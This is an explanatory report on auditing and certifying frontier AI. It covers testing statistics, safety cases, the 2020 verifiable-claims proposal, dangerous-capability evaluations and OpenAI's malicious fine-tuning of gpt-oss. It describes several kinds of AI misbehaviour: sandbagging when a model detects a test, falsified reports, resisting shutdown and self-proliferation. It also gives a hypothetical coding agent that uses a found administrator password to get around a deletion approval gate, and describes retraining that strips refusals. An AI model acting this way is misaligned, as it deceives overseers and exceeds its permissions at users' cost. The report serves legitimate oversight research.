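# Auditing and certifying advanced AI systems whose capabilities raise accident and misuse risk

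## What audits and certificates are, and where ordinary testing stops working

An AI audit is a structured, evidence-based check of an AI developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. A certificate is a formal statement from a recognised body that a system or organisation meets such a standard. Both serve people who must rely on something they cannot inspect themselves, such as customers, insurers and regulators. Accountants, aircraft engineers and testing laboratories developed the techniques. Researchers and governments are now trying to apply them to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI at or near the current limit of capability.

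Audits and certificates are hardest to transfer to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm by accident or through malicious use. Ordinary testing means trying a product many times and counting the failures, but when harms are rare and severe, a tester can do this for a very long time and learn little.

### Audits, certificates and assurance

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its *AS 1000* (2024) is the general standard for their audits. The auditor looks for material misstatements in the company's accounts, whether from error or fraud, and then gives an opinion or states that no opinion is possible. The auditor must be independent of the company in fact and in appearance, and may assume neither that the managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. Investors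 get "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

Assurance here means the justified confidence that an audit gives to people who did not carry it out. It comes in degrees. An auditor who saw the bank records can give more assurance than one who had to rely on the finance director's word.

ISO, the international standards organisation, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. For example, an aircraft's type certificate includes the design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations that the aircraft meets and any further conditions, according to *Type certificate* in the US Code of Federal Regulations. It therefore covers one design, flown within stated limits, and supports no conclusion about anything else. A certificate is also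 not a legal guarantee, according to a note in ISO's vocabulary standard. *Attestation*, from the European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X, reproduces that note.

Scope matters as much for AI. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group. An employer can pass such an audit even if no one has examined the part that does the harm.

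*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities that go into most audits. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation measures or describes a property, such as how often the model writes working attack code. An auditor who only verifies is limited to the claims the developer chose to make, while evaluation alone may not reveal that staff ignore the written safety policy.

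### Kinds of risk, and what a tester needs to see

Accident risk is the risk of harm from a system that behaves in a way neither its developer nor its user intended. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions with tools over many steps, might delete a live database when its user wanted a copy. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses a system to do damage, as when a criminal gets a model to write the code for a break-in. Systemic risk is harm that spreads widely or arises from many systems and institutions interacting: if hundreds of banks and hospitals build on the same model, a fault in one update reaches them all at once. (The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a narrower legal meaning, which it ties to the most capable general-purpose models.)

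The same capability can raise the risk of both accidents and misuse. Skill at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, helps criminals and also makes a misbehaving agent harder to contain. But the two risks call for different evidence. With misuse, a person supplies the bad intention, so auditors mainly need to know what the model can do. With accidents, they also need to know what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, which researchers call its propensity. A single success proves a capability, but a propensity is more like a frequency, and it changes with the situation. A model may be truthful in conversation and still falsify a report when its task rewards a good result.

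A test that fails to find a capability proves much less than one that finds it, because the tester may not have tried hard enough. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompting, tools or further training. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate of harm depends on the elicitation procedure as well as the model, and also on the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and how they draw their samples, so the rate can change even when the model stays the same.

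How well testers can elicit a model's capabilities depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send requests and see the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts), the raw scores it gives to possible next words, or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Testers with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals and then see what it can do. Testers with only black-box access have to get past refusals by prompting, and cannot easily tell whether a model that doesn't help is refusing or lacks the ability.

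### What product certification takes for granted

Certification of ordinary products relies on assumptions that usually hold and go unstated, such as that the product has a fixed intended use. An aircraft's operating limitations, for example, set out its intended use. A frontier model has no comparable limits, since the same model drafts letters, writes software and runs as an agent inside a company's network.

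The product also stays the same after the inspector leaves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations section *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a manufacturer needs a new certificate if it changes an aircraft so much that the authorities would have to investigate it almost from scratch. AI developers constantly change their systems without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. A new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests can change what users can do, so an audit of last month's configuration may no longer apply.

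Engineers also know how the product can fail. They can list a braking system's functions and work out what happens when each one fails. Developers have no such list for a model that learned its abilities from data, and they discover some of those abilities only after training. Aviation has an agreed standard to test against, and manufacturers know in advance which methods of analysis the regulator accepts. Standards for outside assessment of frontier AI are only beginning to emerge, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers can often influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

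Finally, an ordinary product does not react to being tested. A turbine blade behaves the same on a test bench as in flight under the same load. An AI model, however, can recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and may then deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

Aircraft do not fully meet all of these assumptions either. Modern flight software is too complex to test in every state, and AI auditors can learn from how aviation engineers deal with this problem, which is partly statistical.

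### What ten thousand clean runs establish

Let a model give a harmful answer with a fixed probability *p* on each request. A tester makes *n* independent requests and sees no harmful answer. The probability of that clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with it, set the probability at 5% and solve:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small *p*, *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

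This "rule of three" gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval and is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

The bound on the failure rate after 10,000 clean runs is 3 in 10,000. A service that answers 100 million requests a day could therefore give 30,000 harmful answers every day and still be consistent with the test result. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tester cannot determine this from the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by volume, but only as a first approximation for independent requests under fixed conditions. The failure rate also depends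 on how the tester defines a failure. Counting every answer that is not a refusal gives a higher rate than counting only harmful answers in the same transcripts.

Kaur reverses the calculation, working out how often a model with a known rate of harm would pass. In the table below, the second and third columns follow Kaur's calculations, and the last is the rate of harm multiplied by 100 million.

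| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 10,000 runs are all clean | Clean runs needed to push the chance of a false pass below 5% | Harmful answers a day at 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | 299 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | practically zero | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% | 29,956 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% | 299,572 | 1,000 |

Kaur aims partly to defend such tests, and the top row supports the defence. A few hundred prompts with no harmful response are good evidence against a harm that would occur once in a hundred requests. The tests fall short in the lower rows, where harms are rarer. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for common harms but far too few for rare ones.

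Real tests also provide weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the prompts are not independent. Test writers tend to produce them in families of variants on one template. If each family has 25 members and the answers within a family are only slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), Kaur calculates that the set carries about as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size. With that rough correction, 10,000 clean runs would be consistent with about 100,000 harmful answers a day.

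To lower the bound to one expected failure a day at this volume, a developer would need 300 million independent clean runs, or three full days of traffic. A large company could probably afford the computing. But a person, or more likely another model, would still have to judge all 300 million answers, and the results would not show any kind of harm that the judge systematically missed.

### One failure in a billion hours

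Aviation engineers work to a much stricter limit. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises manufacturers on how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe. Any failure condition that would be catastrophic, normally with the loss of the aircraft, has to be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

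This figure came from estimates and assumptions, not testing. In the 1960s, the British authorities certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that rate, which is one per billion hours.

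By the rule of three, demonstrating the figure by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In 1993 the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing alone cannot demonstrate such reliability in software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

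They also examined the likely ways around the problem. Testers might repair each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. On that trend, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years of running time. Or a manufacturer might install several separately written programs and let them outvote a faulty one. The very low combined failure rate then depends on the programs failing independently, and no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates. An AI developer who multiplies the miss rates of a model's refusals, a filter and a monitor also assumes that they fail independently.

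Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming for software is "relatively modest". Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. For a system that receives one input a month, 16 days of testing would be enough. A service with 100 million requests a day receives more than a thousand a second, so it falls far outside this exception.

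### Why the bound fails for misuse

The calculations so far assume that requests in deployment resemble those in the test. This approximation is acceptable for many accidents, but it fails for misuse because an adversary chooses the inputs.

The 3/*n* bound applies to the average failure rate over the mix of prompts the tester drew from. Kaur states formally that a clean result on one distribution of prompts sets no upper limit on the rate of harm under another, unless there is some further reason to think the two are alike. If one prompt in a billion gets past a model's refusals, random testing will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds it will use it every time and may post it online, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it is close to 100%. Attackers can also retry. A request with a 1-in-1,000 chance of working has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts.

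A tester of misuse risk therefore cares less about how often harmful answers occur than about whether any input produces them and how much skill it takes to find such an input. It also matters how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with other resources, which is called uplift. A dangerous answer that anyone could have found in a library adds little uplift.

The usual method is red-teaming, in which people or other models attack the system and adapt as they learn. By Kaur's calculations, good red-teaming appears far more efficient than a fixed list of prompts. In an invented example, a campaign has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptably safe one. If the campaign fails to break the model, that is about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. But a campaign of a hundred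 linked attempts counts as only one trial. The auditor also has to estimate the 90% figure, ideally by running the same attack on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none publish the resulting success rate, which readers need in order to tell a safe model from a weak attack.

A model that detects it is being tested makes the test statistics unreliable, even when there is no attacker. If it uses one strategy for the whole test, its answers all depend on that strategy, and 10,000 of them may provide little more information than one.

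### The safety case

Aviation regulators dealt with the limits of testing by also requiring manufacturers to argue that their aircraft are safe. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states they might enter. So manufacturers also have to show that they developed the system in a disciplined way and understand how it could fail. Engineers trace the effects of each component's failure up through the aircraft. They also start from each possible catastrophe and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and they look for common causes that could defeat several safeguards together. The design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The one-in-a-billion figure is part of this analysis, but the FAA does not accept it alone. If experience shows that a failure can happen,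 a manufacturer cannot rule it out by calculation alone.

In other safety-critical fields, engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with a main claim, divide it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attach evidence and assumptions to each.

An AI developer might claim, for example, that offering a model through its own website will not materially help anyone to make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, which requires evidence from testers who tried hard to draw that knowledge out, preferably with the model's refusals removed. Or it could concede the knowledge and argue that filters block dangerous requests, which requires evidence from people who tried to get past the filters. The first argument needs new evidence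 if the company later gives the model a tool for searching the scientific literature. The second fails if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filters. A reader given only a test score could not see either weakness.

A safety case does not strengthen the evidence it cites, so ten thousand clean runs support the same bound on the failure rate with or without one. The developer usually writes the argument and has an interest in its conclusion, and the argument can leave out a hazard that nobody thought of. It is also unclear how to combine the evidence. Kaur suggests that a safety case is unsound if it claims more confidence than its combined evidence could support, but doubts that this idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers and judgement. A safety case does at least give an auditor specific claims to check. How far an auditor can check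 them depends on access, which is why the AI Assurance Levels, a four-grade scale from 2026, tie confidence to what the auditor saw. For the same reason, a 2020 report had already examined how developers could make claims that outsiders can verify.

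## The 2020 proposal for verifiable claims and the 2023 turn to dangerous capabilities

Proposals for auditing AI developers followed several years of work on what could go wrong. That work began with malicious use and soon widened to include the pressures under which companies build AI.

### Misuse, accidents and the pressures behind them

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) summarised a 2017 workshop in Oxford and the research that followed it. They described AI as dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence. A program that examines software for vulnerabilities, for example, is useful to both the defender and the attacker. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and new ones possible. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or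 colleague. This works better than sending everyone the same email, but it takes skilled labour. If AI does the research and writing, the fraudster can send tailored messages to many people and may not need to speak their language.

Dual use makes inspection harder, because the harmful function and the useful one are often the same. The 2018 report covered people who set out to do harm and excluded threats that arise without that intention, such as when competitors all cut back on safety to keep up with each other.

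Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, took up these omitted threats. They argued that talk of "misuse" and "accidents" leads people to focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misused the system or the system malfunctioned. The causes, they wrote, often lie further back, in the incentives and competitive environment in which people make decisions, which they called "structure".

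The main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. An auditor who tested only how well the car detected pedestrians could have missed both the disabled brake and the pressures that led engineers to disable it.

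Structure can also cause harm when no system malfunctions and nobody misuses one. If AI helps one country track another's missile submarines, the second country may feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. An audit of a single product would not reveal that risk. But a later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treats structural risk as overlapping with accidents and misuse, and the Uber crash was both an accident and a result of competition.

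### What makes a claim verifiable

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles. These were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed its own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by 59 authors led by Miles Brundage, proposed that developers make verifiable claims instead. A verifiable claim is a statement precise enough to be falsifiable, and evidence and argument can show how likely it is to be true. Brundage and his co-authors did not ask for mathematical proof, which they thought was out of reach for most claims about AI.

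The 2020 proposal gives examples of developers' claims that vary in how easily they can be checked. An auditor can fairly easily check a promise to follow a published data-handling protocol by comparing the protocol with the logs, but a promise to act in line with society's interests is too vague to refute.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also predicted that verifiable claims would ease the competitive pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described. A company that can confirm that its rivals are taking the same precautions has less reason to drop its own. The same problem arises in arms control, where states that cannot see whether others are complying may assume the others are cheating, and cheat too.

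The report recommended ten mechanisms for producing or checking evidence, which it grouped under institutions, software and hardware.

| Mechanism | Problem in 2020 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| *Institutions* | | |
| Third-party auditing | Outsiders could not check what developers claimed | A task force should study how to conduct audits and pay for them |
| Red-team exercises | Developers overlooked risks that an attacker might exploit | Developers should run exercises and share their methods |
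| Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders had little reason to look for flaws and no formal way to report them | Developers should try paying for such reports |
| Sharing of AI incidents | A company that disclosed a failure bore the cost while others got the benefit | Developers should share more, partly through common databases |
| *Software* | | |
| Audit trails | Developers kept no traceable log of how they designed, trained and ran a system | Standards bodies should set requirements for safety-critical uses |
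| Interpretability | Nobody could see why a model produced a given output | Developers and funders should support research that helps auditors |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Training data could leak, and few developers had the skills to prevent it | Developers should share tools and measure them against common standards |
| *Hardware* | | |
| Secure hardware | Specialised AI chips lacked the protected areas found on ordinary processors | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips |
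| Precise measurement of computing power | Developers had no standard way to report how much they used | At least one laboratory should account for a whole project in detail |
| Computing power for academics | Universities could not afford to check claims about large systems | Governments should pay for more |

The mechanisms support each other. An auditor can do little without an audit trail, for example, and can ask better questions after reading about other companies' incidents. The 2020 proposal also suggested that auditors assess the quality of a developer's red-teaming, which would make auditing a check on the other mechanisms.

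Under the 2020 proposal, auditing could take four forms. An independent body could audit companies with government backing and the power to punish, government agencies could do all the auditing themselves, one or more private expert organisations could do it, or a company could audit itself and publish some of the results. Only the first two are backed by state power. The last gives outsiders the least assurance, because the company chooses both what to examine and what to reveal.

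Whichever of these forms auditing took, the auditors would have lacked a method. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledged that nobody had yet established techniques or best practices for auditing AI systems, and looked for a starting point in the safety cases that engineers write in nuclear power, aviation and defence.

### Taking a safety claim apart

Many safety cases follow a method called Claims-Arguments-Evidence, in which engineers must also give an argument for why the evidence supports each claim. The smaller claims under the main one are called subclaims, and any claim the developer offers without support counts as an assumption.

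Suppose a company claims that its coding agent is safe to use on customers' live databases. "Safe" is too vague to test, so the company claims instead that, in its current configuration, the agent never deletes a live record unless one of the customer's employees has approved that deletion. The new claim is easier to check but covers less, since an agent could satisfy it and still send the records to a stranger. The 2020 proposal describes this as a general problem, because the broad properties people care about most, such as safety, are the hardest to verify.

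The company then divides the concrete claim into subclaims and attaches evidence to each:

- Every deletion command from the agent passes through an approval gate. The evidence is the design of the permissions, along with a report from a red team that tried to get around the gate.
- The gate blocks any command that nobody has approved. The gate is a small piece of ordinary software, so engineers may be able to prove this mathematically.
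- The approval request describes the deletion accurately. The agent writes the request, so the evidence has to come from test runs in which someone compares each request with the actual command.
- Customers use the configuration that the auditor examined. The evidence is a log of every change since the audit.

The company also assumes that employees read a request before they approve it.

Each subclaim still needs an argument linking it to its evidence. If testers find no misleading request in 3,000 runs, the rule of three puts the rate of such requests below about 1 in 1,000. Applying that figure to customers requires a further argument that the test databases and tasks are enough like the real ones. An auditor might accept the proof about the gate but reject this comparison, and everyone could then see exactly what was in dispute.

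The subclaim that every command passes through the gate is the most vulnerable. An agent that is good at searching a network might find an old administrator's password in a forgotten file, log in to the database directly, and delete records without the gate receiving a command. The red team might have found this route, but only if it thought to look for that skill. Even an honest company would have left the skill out of its claims to the auditor if it did not know its agent had it.

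### Searching for what nobody has claimed

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made such unknown abilities the main object of testing. The researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. Their examples of extreme risk were harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They observed that developers often fail to foresee what a new model can do, and that few existing tests looked for abilities that could cause such harm.

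The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm. The paper lists nine such capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and self-proliferation (escaping its environment and running copies of itself elsewhere). Alignment evaluations test whether the model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown or by pursuing goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it.

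The rule connecting the two is that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself behaves badly. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended. A weak model does not need the harder test of whether it behaves as intended, since misbehavior matters less when the model could not do much damage.

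Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to affect decisions throughout a model's life. Developers would test smaller models for early warnings before a large training run, then repeat the tests at intervals during the run. If a result was bad enough, they should delay or pause the run, then change the training method or build a weaker model. They would release the model gradually, widening access as evidence of safety accumulated, and test it again whenever it gained new tools. The results would also determine how strictly the developer isolated and monitored the model, because attacks might come from the model itself. Testing could be required even before the company's own engineers used the model.

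Some of this work had already started. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind was using a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

These tests change the auditor's task. In the 2020 proposal, the developer knows something that outsiders do not, and the auditor checks whether the developer has described it truthfully. But a developer may not know whether its model has a dangerous capability. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. An honest and competent auditor who examined GPT-3 at its release would probably have underestimated what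 it could do.

An auditor who searches for a capability has to decide what to look for, how hard to try and when to stop, while one who checks a claim already knows what to examine and when the work is finished. Searching requires skills closer to an attacker's than an accountant's. If the search finds nothing, the auditor can report only that this team did not find the capability with the access it had and the effort it made.

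The 2020 report included searching for problems through red teams and bounties, but it gave red-teaming to developers and bounties to members of the public, while auditors were mainly to assess claims. In the 2023 proposal, an outside auditor evaluates the model directly and helps to judge whether it is safe to release. Auditors still have claims to assess, because a developer that releases a model after a search for a dangerous capability finds nothing is in effect claiming that the model lacks that capability. This claim is verifiable in the 2020 report's sense, and a single demonstration of the capability can refute it.

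Alignment evaluations are harder, and the authors expected comprehensive ones to be the most difficult part of the program. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down reveals little about what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. Testers would need to observe the model in many different settings and ideally examine its internal workings.

The paper left out structural risks on the grounds that they depend too much on conditions outside the model. Tests of a model's capabilities would therefore not have caught Uber's disabled brake. Finding such a problem requires examining the company, including who may switch off a safeguard and what they stand to gain.

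### Objections to outside audits

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) considered licensing auditors after a standard course of training, but doubted that one licence could cover so many methods and uses of AI. It considered a narrower licence more realistic, perhaps for people who test how models respond to hostile inputs. The turn to dangerous capabilities probably made licensing harder still. An examination can test whether candidates know the established methods, but an auditor searching for an unknown capability may have to invent new ones. Auditors without a licence have to earn trust in some other way. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter update of the 2020 report, argued that audits help only if people trust the auditors and if a company that fails suffers for it.

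The 2020 report listed the audited companies, the industry's largest firms and taxpayers as possible funders of audits, but did not choose among them. It also discussed a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the level of safety it wants and private organisations compete to provide the oversight.

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) described a related dilemma: cheap but inaccurate tests achieve nothing, while accurate tests that are hard to run favour rich companies over small ones. It suggested that every developer of the largest models run fast, automated tests that err towards false alarms rather than missed dangers, and that experts investigate only the models these tests flag. This would save money, but the automated tests can catch only what their designers thought of, a serious weakness in a search for unknown capabilities. Anthropic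 would be subject to such rules and so has an interest in their design, though it conceded that its own internal testing was insufficient because a single private company was making the decisions.

Auditors can protect commercial secrets as accountants do, by seeing confidential material under agreed conditions and publishing only their conclusions. Dangerous capabilities add another reason for secrecy, because the evidence itself can be harmful. Shevlane and colleagues warned that test results could encourage new weapons programs, and that a good method for drawing out a dangerous skill would also help a criminal who had a similar model.

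Published tests can also stop working, because developers may train a model on the test questions, by accident or in order to pass. The paper compared deliberate cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and advised developers and auditors to keep some tests private. But the public would then have to trust certificates based on tests it cannot read.

The hardest problem is proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Testers cannot foresee every way a model could cause a disaster. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on smaller ones may give no warning, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues raised all of these points. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and feared that companies would release risky models because they trusted the results too much. These problems limit what can be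 guaranteed by a certificate, but they are a weak argument against testing, because testers may find a dangerous capability before the public has access to the model.

### The ten mechanisms in 2026

Most of the ten mechanisms existed in some form within two years. By the end of 2021, according to Avin and colleagues, large companies and government laboratories had red teams, and Twitter had offered bounties for finding bias in its image cropping. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, was running a database of incidents. Free software for privacy-preserving machine learning was spreading, and interpretability research was growing. Audit trails had advanced least, with templates for documenting models but no general standard for what to log.

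Red-teaming has since become routine at the leading developers. The United States now has a National AI Research Resource, which gives academics some of the computing power that the 2020 report recommended for them. Manufacturers have built secure enclaves into some specialised AI chips. Measurement of computing power seems to have moved more slowly; in their 2026 paper on frontier auditing, Brundage and colleagues still say that auditors should be able to see how a company allocates its computing power.

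Third-party auditing exists, but most of it is shallow. The same paper found that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. Companies that grant deeper access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. The paper places the best current practice at AAL-1, the lowest of its four assurance levels. An accreditation program for auditors and a body to supervise them are still recommendations.

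AVERI, an institute that Brundage launched in January 2026, is a rough successor to the task force that the 2020 report called for. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage traces the idea partly to that report. AVERI studies standards and policies for audits and does not plan to conduct audits as a business. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

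Weak demand for verification may be as great an obstacle as technical limits. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, contends that buyers still cannot tell responsible AI from an imitation of it, so the market does not reward developers for acting responsibly. The 2020 proposal had warned that customers might not insist on verification even where it was possible, and concluded that governments would have to require developers to provide evidence for their important claims.

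## Testing for misuse: biological risk and the release of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight language models, meaning that anyone can download their weights and run them. The larger model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company can adapt it to its own work without sending data to OpenAI, and a criminal can use it just as privately. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release.

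The developer of an open-weight model has to find dangers before release, because it can't respond to them later by adding a filter or closing accounts, as it could if it kept the weights on its own servers. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this doesn't test the model an attacker would use, since an attacker can retrain the downloaded model until it stops refusing. People had already published "uncensored" versions of other open-weight models.

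### Training a model to be as harmful as possible

Wallace and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, did this retraining themselves and called it malicious fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model). They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could substantially improve an existing one.

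The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b in two stages. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. Its scores on general science questions did not fall. They then trained one version in biology, using a web browser and material from experts, and another in hacking, using 264 practice puzzles. They used OpenAI's own training software, which is probably better than most attackers could obtain.

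They compared the results with two standards. The absolute one was the "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model is rated High if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below that level, so if the maliciously trained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High as well.

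The other standard was marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. An attacker who can already download an equally capable model gains little from another one. The researchers compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists usually pick up through practice. It scored below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It answered written questions well but was weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, scoring below OpenAI's median expert score of 42%. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

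The hacking version barely improved, scoring three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. Every model failed every exercise in a simulated network unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

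OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field and added little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger. The researchers gave malicious training only to gpt-oss, not to the models they compared it with, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds. The test of absolute risk may understate the danger, because the researchers used small training sets and simple tools, and a more inventive attacker might have got more out of the model. The researchers also did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though one comparison suggested that cutting back such data had made little difference.

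Marginal risk also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and they made it look less significant though it had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach High. Ten releases that each improved by three points on a benchmark would add up to a 30-point gain, and each one could pass a test of marginal risk.

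By November 2026 the comparison model had changed to Kimi K3. The American developer Reflection, which was preparing to release its open-weight model Beam, ran a small trial to see whether Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3 did. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the difference was not statistically significant. A small trial would often produce that result even if Beam gave noticeably more help.

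### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio, and METR, the non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a trial run on an older model, and they had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI reported acting on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

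Some of these changes made the tests more demanding. OpenAI added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which the model was furthest behind experts. It also built a new test from procedures not available online, so the model could not have memorised the answers, and it reported refusals separately from other failures.

OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best, which OpenAI expected to add little to its partial experiments. The second was to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, in decisions about the High level, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because removing it would have left a gap. The third was to add a comparison that scored closed models' refusals as zero, which OpenAI thought would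 reveal little because those models seldom refused the test questions.

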